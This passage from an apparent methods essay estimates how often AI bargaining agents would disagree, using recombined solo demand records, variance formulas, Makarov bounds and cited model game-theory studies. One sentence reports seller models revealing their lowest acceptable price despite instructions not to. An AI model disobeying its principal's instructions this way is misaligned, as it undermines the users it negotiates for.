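Economists were using the method on people before anyone formalized it. Mitzkewitz and Nagel (1993), in *Experimental Results on Ultimatum Games with Incomplete Information*, studied games in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. Each subject wrote down a complete strategy in advance, so the experimenters could work out what would have happened between any two subjects and use this to estimate the distribution of profits. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, applied the same idea to matching games, which reward two people only if they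 make the same choice.

Mullin and Reiley (2006), in *Recombinant Estimation for Normal-Form Games*, turned the practice into a general method and gave it its name. They applied it to two two-player games, a sealed-bid auction and an ultimatum game, where recombining the data improved precision as much as collecting 40 to 200 percent more of it. They expected even larger gains in games with three or more players, because far more groups are possible.

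The method requires choices that a player would have made against any counterpart. Bergstrom, Bergstrom and Garratt (2009), in *Ideal Bootstrapping and Exact Recombination*, explain that sealed-bid auctions qualify because nobody communicates before bidding, so a bidder placed in another group would have made the same bid. A sealed demand qualifies for the same reason, provided the agent doesn't know its counterpart, but an offer from the middle of a negotiation doesn't, because it depends on the other side's last offer. For agents that haggle, the quantity to recombine is therefore the least each would accept.

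Researchers already recombine the choices of language models. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* uses a coordination index, the chance that two randomly chosen players pick the same option. If $m_j$ of $n$ players pick option $j$, the index is

$$\sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j - 1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Each model answered every multiple-choice question 90 times, with the options in three different orders, and the experiment compared the models with about 50 people. The people had answered under three instructions: to pick an answer, to guess a partner's answer, or to try to match a partner's answer. The index has to be computed separately for each instruction, since people who know they have a partner may choose differently, and mixing the three sets would pair choices from different games.

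A closer parallel is the word game Scattergories, in which a valid answer scores only if no other player gives it. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, sampled a set of answers from each of six small open models and used them to calculate the models' expected scores without playing any games. The calculations covered games of various sizes, including games between different models. Which model did best depended on the number of competitors, and testing each model's answers in isolation would not have shown this.

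Raghavan also describes an error that can arise in self-play. A program that draws two answers with replacement from one model's recorded answers will sometimes draw the same recorded answer twice and count it as a match. In the demand game, this would pair a recorded demand of 60 with itself and count a disagreement, even though both sides of the pair are the same demand. The solution is to exclude these pairings, as the coordination index does by using $m_j - 1$. For agent A, the error averages 1.6 points with five recorded demands and less than a tenth of a point with 100.

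The bootstrap, a standard way of reusing a sample, draws with replacement, and Bergstrom and colleagues recommend it for small samples despite the bias. One of their examples works like self-play by an agent that demands 40 or 60 equally often, which has a true disagreement rate of 25 percent. With four recorded demands, the typical error is about 31 points for two played games, 27 for recombination and 26.9 for the bootstrap, so the bootstrap's advantage over recombination is negligible. (The paper prints a mean squared error of 37/1024 for the bootstrap, which would be a large advantage, but the outcomes it lists give 37/512.) For two different agents, drawing with or without replacement gives the same rate, because a program draws only one demand from each sample.

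### The standard error

Statisticians call this kind of average over all combinations of observations a U-statistic. It is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many samples, and it has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate that makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. Mullin and Reiley proposed a way to calculate its standard error, but simulations suggest that their method tends to underestimate it. The usual large-sample formula for U-statistics is safer.

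With 100 demands from each agent there are 10,000 comparisons, but they are not independent, because each demand appears in 100 of them. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of less than half a percentage point, about nine times too small. The same problem arises in clinical trials that compare every treated patient with every untreated one. *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies* (2026) describes the solution of calculating an average result for each participant and measuring how much those averages vary.

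For A and B, this means finding each demand's own chance of a clash:

| | Chance of a clash | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A's 40, 50 and 60 | 20%, 20%, 70% | $\sigma_A^2 = 0.04$ |
| B's 40, 50 and 70 | 0%, 20%, 100% | $\sigma_B^2 = 0.13$ |

The variances take into account how often each agent makes each demand. Brunner and Konietschke (2024), in *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance*, give the exact variance for a close relative of this estimate. Their version counts a tie as half, which here would mean treating each exact split as half a disagreement and would raise the forecast to 48 percent. With exact splits counted as agreements, their correction for ties drops out and leaves

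$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{(n_B - 1)\,\sigma_A^2 + (n_A - 1)\,\sigma_B^2 + \theta(1-\theta)}{n_A\,n_B}.$$

With $\theta = 0.3$ and 100 demands from each agent, the variance is

$$\frac{99 \times 0.04 + 99 \times 0.13 + 0.21}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0017,$$

and the standard error is its square root, about 4.1 percentage points. If A and B played each other 100 times, the standard error of the observed rate would be $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/100}$, or about 4.6 points. In practice the tester doesn't know the true chances and uses the fractions in the two samples instead. Brunner and Konietschke show that the commonest estimate of this kind is biased in small samples. For A and B the bias is trivial, since even with ten demands each it would overstate the variance by only about 2 percent.

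Recombination is therefore equivalent to having about 23 percent more data here, a smaller gain than Mullin and Reiley found in their applications. The gain depends on how much of the variance in outcomes comes from the particular combination of demands. The variance of a single game is 0.21. A's demand accounts for 0.04 of this and B's for 0.13. The remaining 0.04 comes from the combination, and recombination averages away nearly all of it. If two agents each demanded 40 or 60 equally often, the gain would be 50 percent, because a demand of 60 fails only if it meets another 60. If A's counterpart always demanded 50, the gain would be zero, because A's demand alone would determine the result.

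The two variances also show which agent to sample next. Another 100 demands from B would reduce the standard error to 3.2 points, while another 100 from A would reduce it only to 3.9. When B demands 70, it conflicts with every demand A makes, so any error in how often B demands 70 directly affects the forecast.

For a margin of 5 points either way at 95 percent confidence, the tester needs about 261 demands from each agent, or 323 played games. Estimating a whole curve to the same accuracy takes 738 demands, far more than the forecast needs, because the forecast is a single number. The 261 figure assumes independent samples. If repeated wordings reduce 740 demands from each agent to the equivalent of 90, the standard error is more than 4 points instead of 1.5. The standard error also measures only sampling error. With a million demands from each agent, it would be close to zero even if A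 treated B quite differently from the panel.

### One sample, many pairs

The larger reduction in the number of demands needed comes from using each agent's sample in more than one pair. In the earlier example of 16 agents with 100 demands each, each sample is used in 15 of the 120 pairs. If all the pairs resembled A and B, matching the precision of those forecasts by playing games would take about 123 games per pair, or 29,520 demands, more than 18 times the 1,600 in the solo records. Reusing samples across pairs accounts for a factor of 15, and recombining demands within each pair accounts for the remaining factor of 1.23.

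Reusing an agent's sample across several forecasts makes the errors in those forecasts correlated. Suppose A's sample of 100 happens to contain six more demands of 60 than it should, 26 instead of 20, and six fewer demands of 50. The forecast against B rises from 30 to 33 percent, and the forecast against an agent that always demands 50 rises from 20 to 26 percent. None of A's other forecasts can fall, since a higher demand never makes a clash less likely. Averaging A's 15 forecasts would therefore remove very little of this error, and a tester who wants to know how often A disagrees with the whole group needs a larger sample from A.

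Shared errors do less harm to comparisons. A company choosing which of five models should bargain with a supplier's agent would use the same sample of that agent's demands in all five forecasts. If the sample contained too many high demands, it would raise all five forecast disagreement rates, though not always by the same amount, so the ranking of the models would usually be more reliable than any single rate.

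## When shared circumstances move both demands

Two agents that never react to each other can still make correlated demands if both respond to the same circumstances. Suppose two agents divide the profits of joint projects. Each demands 60 out of 100 when the prompt calls the project a contest and 40 when it calls it a partnership, and each wording appears half the time. They disagree only when both demand 60, because only then do the demands total more than 100. A forecast that treats their demands as independent puts the chance of this at 25 percent. But both agents always read the same prompt, so they both demand 60 and disagree in 50 percent of their games.

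Roles can have the opposite effect. Suppose each agent demands 60 when it sells and 40 when it buys, and spends half its time in each role. The solo records and the forecast are the same as before, but every game has one seller and one buyer, so the demands always total 100 and the agents never disagree.

| A and B demand | Pooled forecast | Wording moves both the same way | Roles move them apart |
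|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 | 25% | 50% | never |
| 40 and 60 | 25% | never | 50% |
| 60 and 40 | 25% | never | 50% |
| 60 and 60 (disagreement) | 25% | 50% | never |

In symbols, let $h_A(s)$ and $h_B(s)$ be the chances that A and B demand 60 in situation $s$. If their draws are independent within each situation, the disagreement rate is

$$E[h_A h_B] = E[h_A]\,E[h_B] + \text{Cov}(h_A, h_B),$$

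where the averages run over situations. The pooled forecast is the product $0.5 \times 0.5$ and leaves out the covariance, which is $+0.25$ in the wording example and $-0.25$ in the role example.

Software engineers ran into the same problem when they had separate teams write versions of one program to make systems safer. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* builds on Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 result that independently written versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The paper shows that joint failures are less likely when the teams use different methods.

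### Forecasting within each situation

The remedy is to make a separate forecast for each situation and then average the forecasts. If the pair will meet situation $s$ in a fraction $p_s$ of its games, the rate is

$$\sum_s p_s \sum_x f_A(x \mid s)\,\bigl[1 - F_B(1 - x \mid s)\bigr].$$

The order of the steps matters. Averaging the records before forecasting gives 25 percent again, because it matches A's demands from one situation with B's demands from another.

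Real agents probably respond less sharply than these. Suppose each demands 60 in 80 percent of contests and 20 percent of partnerships. The pooled forecast is still 25 percent. The separate forecasts are 64 percent ($0.8^2$) for contests and 4 percent ($0.2^2$) for partnerships, which average 34 percent.

This method still assumes that the two agents' demands are independent within each situation, which is plausible for language models that answer in separate calls. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million rough numerical estimates from 15 open models. Once they accounted for the question and the batch of runs, the errors of two copies of a model were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.03). Across all questions together, the correlation was 0.91 for two answers from one model and 0.59 for answers from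 different models. These are estimation errors, not demands, and the correlation may be weaker in bargaining. But if two agents that each demand 40 or 60 equally often had demands correlated at 0.59, they would disagree about 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if their demands were independent.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tests with right and wrong answers. If the analysis treats all questions as equally hard, models seem to fail together much more often than chance would explain. Accounting for difficulty shrinks this excess considerably and sometimes reverses it.

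The number of demands needed depends on what the tester wants to know. With 100 demands from each agent, split equally between contests and partnerships, the 34 percent average has a standard error of about 3.3 points. The 64 percent forecast for contests has a standard error of 6.4 points, because it uses only half the demands. Reducing that error to 3.3 points would take about 190 contest demands from each agent.

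Three wordings, two roles and four levels of stakes make 24 situations, so 100 demands per agent leave about four for each situation. The average forecast across situations would still be unbiased, but the forecast for any one situation would be nearly useless. Recombining demands only within each situation also gives about 400 comparisons instead of 10,000. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of restricted recombination to count how often two models give the same wrong answer. It pairs only answers to the same question, so five answers per model give up to 25 pairs per question.

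The method keeps the main advantage of solo records. Sixteen agents still need only 16 records, though the records must all cover the same situations.

### Which circumstances move several models at once

A tester can't record everything, so it helps to know what tends to shift different models in the same direction. Prompt wording can shift them greatly. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models from 11 families a vote in which option A was always safe and option B was fatal unless enough others chose it. When the prompt emphasized the voter's own survival, the models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials. When a logically equivalent prompt pointed out that everyone would survive if most people chose B, they chose it in 68.8 percent. The rate rose in every family, though only from 25 to 35 percent for DeepSeek's models.

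Pooling records across wordings can badly mislead a forecast. Between the two wordings, the rate of choosing B rose from 0 to 85 percent for the Llama models and from 0 to 100 percent for the Mistral models. If each wording appeared half the time, pooled records would put the chance that a typical Llama model and a typical Mistral model both choose B at 21 percent. Forecasting each wording separately and averaging the results gives 42.5 percent.

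Smaller changes can also matter. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the larger models cooperated almost every time in the prisoner's dilemma when the options were labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect". Renaming the options "Circle" and "Square" produced a noisy mixture of choices in all four models tested. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) found that adding numerical payoffs to realistic scenarios nudged models towards self-interested play.

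Personas, the characters that instructions assign to an agent, have a less uniform effect. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026), four small open models played environmental policy games in roles such as industrialist and government. With personas, more than 99 percent of the equilibria that the models reached were the environmentally friendly one, even when the prompt showed all the payoffs. In scenarios where polluting was the equilibrium, removing the personas but keeping the payoffs visible led the two Qwen models to reach it in 65 and 90 percent of runs, while Llama and Mistral never did. Two models that behave alike with personas can therefore behave differently once a developer removes them.

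Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested personas and stakes together in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They multiplied every payoff by a constant, which should make no difference to a player who cares only about the payoffs. At the two smallest scales, all five commercial models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did the reverse. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 percent depending on the scale. Changing the stakes often moved models in opposite directions, with cooperation rates negatively correlated across scales in six of the ten pairs of models. Pooling data across stakes would therefore make some forecasts too high and others too low.

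None of these games is a negotiation, and the closest bargaining evidence concerns which side knows more. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), the better-informed side did worse, contrary to game theory. All five models gave the buyer the larger share of the gains when only the seller had full information, and the advantage went to the seller when only the buyer had it. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models and told both sides how costly delay was to each. These costs accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the split that the design could explain.

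These results show that a circumstance changes the split, but not whose demand changed. The shares in a completed deal always add up to 100 percent, so if the buyer's share rises by ten points, the buyer may have demanded more, the seller may have demanded less, or both. Which role has the advantage also depends on the model. When Liang and Xu had copies of the same model bargain with each other, the buyer's average share was 40 percent for OpenAI's models, 50 percent for Google's and 70 percent for Alibaba's Qwen.

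Some circumstances that look important have little effect. Shah and colleagues told their house-trading models that the seller was in a strong or a weak position. When the models also had the property details, three of the four reached the same median price either way, and the fourth got a higher price for the weak seller. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) retold a game about contributing to a common fund as a community project. Llama-3.3-70B still contributed about 94 percent of its money. An older OpenAI reasoning model, o1-mini, contributed somewhat more than under the original wording, but still much less than Llama. This comparison uses only one run of the new wording. A tester would generally do better to try several wordings and stakes than to guess which ones matter.

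### When nobody recorded the circumstance

Forecasting by situation is impossible if the record doesn't show which situation produced each demand. That information can be left out by accident. Some of the runs in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment used an older set of prompts. When the analysis ignored differences between runs, the errors of two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same question had a correlation of 0.65. Fortuna and Bertalanič could still identify the prompt version from the prompt's length, so it is worth storing the whole prompt with every demand.

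A shared random seed, the number that fixes a program's chance choices, can also link two agents' demands and is easy to overlook. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, detected no links between a model's answers to different questions when the model drew each answer independently. Links appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a seed or a set of worked examples. In self-play, two copies with the same prompt and seed might make the same demand every time. An agent that demands 40 or 60 out of 100 equally often would then disagree with its copy in 50 percent of games instead of 25.

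If the shared circumstance can't be recovered, it is hard to estimate how strongly the two agents' demands are linked from separate records of each agent's demands. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reached a similar conclusion about software in *Modelling software design diversity*, where they argue that independence is untenable and that the actual dependence is difficult to measure. The separate records still set limits on the disagreement rate.

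### What two solo records prove

Andrey Kolmogorov asked what can be learned about the sum of two quantities from their separate distributions when nothing is known about how the quantities are linked. G. D. Makarov published the answer in 1981, and Frank, Nelsen and Schweizer (1987) showed in *Best-possible bounds for the distribution of a sum* that it follows from an older inequality.

For bargaining, the argument takes only a few lines. Pick any share $x$ of a pie of 1. If A demands more than $x$ and B demands more than $1-x$, they disagree. If neither does, they agree. The disagreement rate is therefore at least the chance that both go over their marks and at most the chance that at least one does. Whatever the link between the demands, this gives

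$$P(D_A > x) + P(D_B > 1-x) - 1 \;\le\; P(\text{disagreement}) \;\le\; P(D_A > x) + P(D_B > 1-x).$$

The forecaster tries every $x$ and keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

In the earlier example, A demands 40, 50 or 60 with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and B demands 40, 50 or 70 with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. With both marks at 50, each agent exceeds its mark in 20 percent of games, so they disagree in at most 40 percent. With A's mark at 39 and B's at 61, A always exceeds its mark and B does so in 20 percent of games, so they disagree in at least 20 percent. The independence forecast of 30 percent happens to be midway between these bounds.

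Both extremes are possible. Imagine ten games in which each agent makes every demand exactly as often as its record shows:

| Games | B demands | A demands, for most disagreement | A demands, for least disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 40 | 50, 40, 40 | 50, 40, 40 |
| Disagreements | | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Disagreement is highest when very high demands are spread across different games. Frank and colleagues take the top part of each agent's distribution, here the highest 40 percent, and pair the two parts in reverse order, so that the highest demands in one meet the lowest in the other. A's 60s then meet B's 50s, B's 70s meet A's 50s, and every one of these games is a clash. Disagreement is lowest when the highest demands meet each other, because two high demands, such as 60 and 70, then produce only one clash.

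Reversing the whole order, so that A's lowest demands met B's highest, would not work, because A's 60s would meet 40s and agree, and the disagreement rate would be 20 percent. The rate would also be 20 percent if the two agents' demands rose and fell perfectly in step. But for the agents that demand only 40 or 60, moving in step produces the highest possible rate, 50 percent. So a forecaster who knows only that some circumstance raises both demands can't tell whether the independence forecast is too high or too low.

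Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, resolved a long-standing confusion about when the limits are attainable. They proved that the limits are always attainable when at least one of the quantities takes discrete values, as demands in whole units do. They also discuss two quantities that are each spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two agents with such demands could never disagree or could almost always disagree, so their separate records would give almost no information about how often they disagree. If one agent always makes the same demand, the limits coincide. Against a B that always demands 50, A disagrees in exactly 20 percent of games, regardless of any shared circumstances.

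Recording even some of the circumstances narrows the range of possible disagreement rates. For the agents that demand 60 in 80 percent of contests and 20 percent of partnerships, the pooled records are consistent with any rate from 0 to 50 percent. When contests and partnerships are recorded separately, the rate must be between 60 and 80 percent in contests and between 0 and 20 percent in partnerships, so the overall rate must be between 30 and 50 percent.

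These limits all assume that each agent's solo distribution still holds when it faces the other. The two agents' demands can be linked in any way, but neither agent can change how often it makes each demand because of its counterpart. In the earlier case where B's reputation provoked A into always demanding 60, the disagreement rate was 70 percent, far outside the range of 20 to 40 percent. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023) extends the limits to distributions that may be wrong by a chosen amount. Even a small allowance for error can widen the range a great deal in the demand game, where moving A's usual demand from 50 to 51 would raise the upper limit from 40 to 70 percent.

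## When a demand depends on the counterpart

The forecasts and limits so far assume that an agent will demand from a new counterpart what it demanded from the panel. This assumption fails for a responsive agent, whose demands depend on the counterpart. Its pooled record can be accurate on average but still wrong for every counterpart it meets.

What the forecast needs is the agent's conditional demand distribution, which records how often it makes each demand against one particular counterpart or kind of counterpart. Let $f_{A\mid B}(x)$ be the fraction of games against B in which A demands $x$, and let $F_{B\mid A}$ be B's cumulative curve against A. If the draws are independent given what each agent knows, the disagreement rate is

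$$\sum_x f_{A\mid B}(x)\,\bigl[1 - F_{B\mid A}(1-x)\bigr].$$

This is the earlier formula with different inputs. The forecaster hoped to avoid measuring these inputs because they differ from pair to pair.

### How an agent learns about its counterpart

An agent can respond only to what it knows or believes about the other side. That information can reach it in four ways:

- a name or description, such as "an experienced buyer" or "an AI model";
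- a record of the counterpart's past play against others;
- messages before or during the bargaining;
- earlier rounds against the same counterpart.

If all four are closed, as when a program sends each of two models a fixed prompt in a separate call, the agents can't respond to each other. Each may still guess what sort of opponent it faces, but that guess can't depend on which opponent it actually faces. Simultaneous choice alone doesn't guarantee this. In the 100-token game that Affonso uses, neither side sees the other's current demand, but a prompt could still describe the opponent.

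An agent has to have the same information about its counterpart in the test as in use. If a tester hides the counterpart's identity but a marketplace displays its name and history of completed deals, the solo record contains no evidence of how the agent will react to that information.

In the house negotiations that Shah and colleagues ran, sellers using three of the four models often disclosed the lowest price they could accept in their messages, despite instructions not to. A buyer that learns this price can safely demand the whole surplus. The same buyer might have asked for half if the seller had not disclosed it.

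### An agent that yields to hard bargainers

An agent R might demand 60 out of 100 against soft counterparts, which demand 40, and 40 against hard counterparts, which demand 60. If a tester plays R against equal numbers of each, R's pooled record shows a demand of 60 in half the games and 40 in the other half.

Now R meets H, which always demands 60. The independence forecast pairs H's 60 with a 60 from R in half the games, so it predicts 50 percent disagreement. But R can tell that H is hard and demands 40 every time, so the true rate is zero. Playing more games against the same panel would only make the 50 percent estimate more precise.

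Against a counterpart that always demands 40, the forecast disagreement rate is zero, which is correct. The forecast payoffs are still wrong, because they are based on R leaving 20 units unclaimed in half the games, when R actually takes 60 every time.

The outcome is less clear when R meets a copy of itself. The self-play forecast is 25 percent, but what happens depends on what each copy takes the other for:

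| First copy takes the second for | Second copy takes the first for | Demands | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| soft | soft | 60 and 60 | disagreement |
| soft | hard | 60 and 40 | agreement |
| hard | soft | 40 and 60 | agreement |
| hard | hard | 40 and 40 | agreement, 20 unclaimed |

Bargaining between two copies always ends in disagreement if each expects the other to be soft, and never does if each expects the other to be hard. Both copies are right only if one expects a soft opponent and the other a hard one. That is unlikely to happen by itself, since two copies of one model with the same information will tend to reach the same conclusion. If each copy expects a soft opponent in a fraction $q$ of games, the disagreement rate is $q^2$ when they judge independently and $q$ when they always reach the same conclusion.

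### When the forecast is too high and when it is too low

Suppose that A and B each demand either 40 or 60. Let $h_A$ be the fraction of games against the panel in which A demands 60, and let $h_{A\mid B}$ be the fraction against B. The forecast is $h_A h_B$ and the true rate is $h_{A\mid B}\,h_{B\mid A}$. If $\delta_A = h_{A\mid B} - h_A$ is the change in A's behaviour when it meets B, and $\delta_B$ is the change in B's, then

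$$\text{true rate} - \text{forecast} = h_B\,\delta_A + h_A\,\delta_B + \delta_A\,\delta_B.$$

If A yields and B doesn't change, $\delta_A$ is negative and $\delta_B$ is zero, so the forecast is too high. For R and H, the error is $1 \times 0.5$, or 50 points. If each side expects the other to yield, both changes are positive, so all three terms are positive and the forecast is too low. For two copies of R that each believe the other is soft, each term is 0.25, so the forecast is 75 points too low.

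When A yields to B and B takes advantage of it, A's change lowers the disagreement rate and B's raises it. If each demanded 60 from the panel in half of games, but against each other A demands it in 20 percent and B in 80 percent, the forecast is 25 percent disagreement and the true rate is 16. The true rate can exceed the forecast, however, if A was much more demanding than B against the panel. If A goes from 90 percent to 70 and B from 30 percent to 50, the forecast is 27 percent and the true rate is 35.

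The arithmetic is longer with other demands, but the two main results still hold because lowering a demand can never turn an agreement into a clash.

The pooled record alone only loosely limits how an agent may have treated one kind of counterpart. If hard counterparts were a fraction $w$ of the panel, A demanded 60 from them at a rate of at most $h_A/w$, where $h_A$ is the rate at which A demanded 60 across all its games. With $w$ at 20 percent and $h_A$ at 50 percent, A may have demanded 60 from hard counterparts at any rate from never to always. With $h_A at 10 percent instead, A demanded 60 in at most half of its games against them.

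Keeping a separate record for each kind of counterpart solves the problem if the forecaster knows which kind B is. With 16 agents and six kinds, this takes 96 records, not many fewer than the 120 pairs. With 100 agents, it takes 600 records instead of 4,950 pairs. The method fails when both agents are responsive, because whether R is soft or hard depends on whom it faces. The tester then has to run some pairs and estimate a pair effect (see the next section).

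### What models do with a description

In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Binchi Zhang and Atrisha Sarkar tested whether four language models adjust their demands to an opponent. They used the game with a prize of 20. When two demands clash in this game, the lower one still earns 80 percent of its value and the higher one earns nothing. If the clashing demands are equal, both earn nothing.

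A player who expects the opponent to demand $a$ therefore has two sensible replies. Conceding means asking for the remainder, $20-a$, and receiving all of it. Undercutting means asking for $a-1$ and receiving 80 percent of it. Undercutting pays more when

$$0.8(a-1) > 20-a, \quad \text{or} \quad a > 11.56.$$

The best reply to a demand of 12 or more is thus one unit less, while the best reply to 11 is 9.

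Zhang and Sarkar changed the payoffs so that a demand would reveal how many steps ahead a player is thinking. Under Nash's rules, the best reply to 15 is 5 and the best reply to 5 is 15, so a player who thinks two steps ahead looks like one who doesn't think ahead at all. In the modified game, a greedy opponent demands 20, one who expects 20 demands 19, one who expects 19 demands 18, and so on down to 11. Each of these ten demands has a different best reply, from 19 down to 11 and then 9.

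The models learned about the opponent in one of two ways. In one condition, the prompt described how the opponent reasons, in words for the four simplest opponents and by a level number for the other six. In the other condition there was no description, but the model could look up 30 demands that the opponent had made against other players. Each model faced each opponent 20 times per condition. These are the percentages of trials in which it made the demand that the experiment scored as correct, or one within a single step of reasoning:

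| Model | Description: exact | Description: within one step | Past demands: exact | Past demands: within one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 | 91.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 83.5 | 94.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.0 | 89.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 86.5 | 89.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When given a description, the models clearly responded to it. Three of them picked the right demand from ten options more than 80 percent of the time. Sonnet usually computed each step correctly but often stopped one step early. Stopping early generally meant matching the opponent's demand instead of undercutting it, and equal demands earn nothing in this game.

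If an agent always gave the best reply, its pooled record would be spread evenly over the ten demands. Only one of those demands, 9, fits within the prize when the opponent demands 11, so the independence forecast for that opponent would be 90 percent disagreement. But the agent would demand 9 every time against that opponent, so the true rate would be zero. For the other nine opponents, the forecast and the true rate would both be 100 percent.

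Those nine cases also show why the experiment can't establish how often such models would disagree under Nash's rules. In this game, the best reply to a demand of 19 is 18, which makes the two demands total 37, while under Nash's rules the best reply is 1. A model that undercuts well has adjusted to its opponent without conceding, and it might or might not concede if incompatible demands earned nothing.

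### What models do with a record of past play

The very low scores for past demands do not reliably show that the models did not use the records, because of how answers were scored. The 30 demands were noisy draws, but answers were scored against the best reply to the opponent's most likely demand, as if the opponent made that demand every time.

One opponent's most likely demand is 19. Under the paper's sampling formula, it demands 19 in about 41 percent of draws, 18 in 24 percent, 17 in 14 percent, and usually something lower in the rest. The paper scores 18 as the correct answer, but 18 earns 14.4 when the opponent demands 19 and almost always nothing otherwise, for an average of about 5.9. A demand of 15 undercuts 88 percent of the draws and earns about 10.5 on average. For all ten opponents, the demand that earns the most on average under this formula differs from the scored answer,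 so an agent that knew the exact probabilities and always made that demand would have scored zero.

Results from another game in the same experiment suggest that the models did use the records. Players choose a number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount, plus 24 if their number is exactly two below the opponent's. The opponents' choices are less noisy here. Every opponent except a purely random one makes its most likely choice at least three quarters of the time. Given only past choices, the models scored between 80.5 and 90.5 percent. Against the opponent that usually picks 52, the answer scored as correct was 50, but the models chose 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Choosing 70 guarantees 70, while choosing 50 earns only about 68 on average because the opponent doesn't always pick 52. Zhang and Sarkar nevertheless count the models' choice of 70 as falling back on a naive choice.

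A demand that the experiment scores as wrong still matters for a forecast, because it can show how a model responds to its opponent. If a model asked for 15 from one opponent and 10 from another, its solo record would be misleading even though both demands scored zero. The published results give the share of correct answers, so a forecaster would need the released logs, which contain the demands, to find out how much each record changed each model's demands.

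Studies of rock-paper-scissors also show that models react to past play. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) tested whether a player's next move depended on the result of the last round, and it did in 63 of 126 model runs and for 36 of 90 people. Reacting did not always help. Against a simple program that repeated its move after a win and switched after a loss, the models won 4.5 more rounds than they lost on average. Against one that switched after a win and repeated its move after a loss, the models lost 6.4 more rounds than they won, while people won 6.4 more than they lost. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) searched for short programs that reproduce players' choices, and the program for Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked the opponent in a more sophisticated way than the one for people.

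### After a clash

When two agents meet repeatedly, the result of one round can influence the demands in the next. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* includes a rule for this, which Tatiana Guy and colleagues based on experiments with people. If a player demanded $a$, the other side demanded $b$ and the pie is $q$, the player's next demand will be close to

$$a + \frac{a}{a+b}\,(q-a-b).$$

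After a clash, the last bracket is negative and the demand falls, though it barely moves if the player asked for half or less. If part of the pie went unclaimed, the demand rises.

Two players who both demand 60 out of 100 exceed the total by 20. Each lowers their demand by 10, and they agree on 50–50 in the next round. Demands of 70 and 50 also exceed the total by 20, but only the first player moves, to about 58, then 54, 52 and 51. This pair disagrees for at least five rounds, so the size of the excess is a poor predictor of how long a disagreement will last.

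The rule can also make a solo record very misleading. Suppose an agent opens at 60 against a panel that always demands 40. The demands use up the pie exactly, so the agent has no reason to move, and its record shows 60 in every round. The forecast for two such agents is 100 percent disagreement. If they actually played ten rounds, they would clash once and then agree on 50–50, for a disagreement rate of 10 percent. (This leaves out the random variation that the model adds to each demand.)

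Guy and colleagues simulated 60-round games between programs that plan ahead. The programs agreed in 77 percent of rounds on average when neither learned from the other's demands, and in 92 percent when both did. These averages cover many settings, which varied the weight each program gave to wasting part of the pie. Learning did not help in every setting, and the lowest agreement rate in any setting fell from 67 percent without learning to 52 percent with it.

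Language models also change their claims after a clash. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports on repeated negotiations in which two agents can overdraw a resource by together claiming more than exists. In games where the scenario stayed the same, the agents repeated their exact joint allocation in 55.1 percent of rounds that followed a round without an overdraw, and in 0.6 percent of rounds that followed an overdraw. At least one agent therefore almost always changed its claim after an overdraw, though this doesn't show which one or by how much. Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44 percent of the other side's proposals and GPT-5 Mini accepted 21 percent, so Sonnet 4.5 would probably yield more often if the two were paired.

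An agent may respond to the same kind of message by conceding or by demanding more. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), 69.4 percent of 1,080 trials ended in agreement. After one agent pushed, the other tended to lower its bid in trials that ended in agreement and to raise it in those that broke down. Conflict escalated in all the breakdowns and in only 2.7 percent of the agreements. Some of this is close to true by definition, since rising bids make agreement harder to reach. Still, a tester can't assume that pressure always moves demands in the same direction.

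Some models even withdraw concessions. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes this in smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini and notes that it is unusual among people, whose offers generally move steadily towards a settlement. Such an agent's latest offer may not be its most generous, which is another reason to be careful with an agent's last standing demand.

### Do models suit their concessions to the other side?

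A model can change its demands during a negotiation without responding much to the counterpart's position. Shah and colleagues varied each side's bargaining power by changing its time pressure and alternatives to a deal. Weak sellers still opened very high, and strong buyers opened very low. The models often conceded faster when they were strong than when they were weak, although a stronger side would be expected to concede more slowly.

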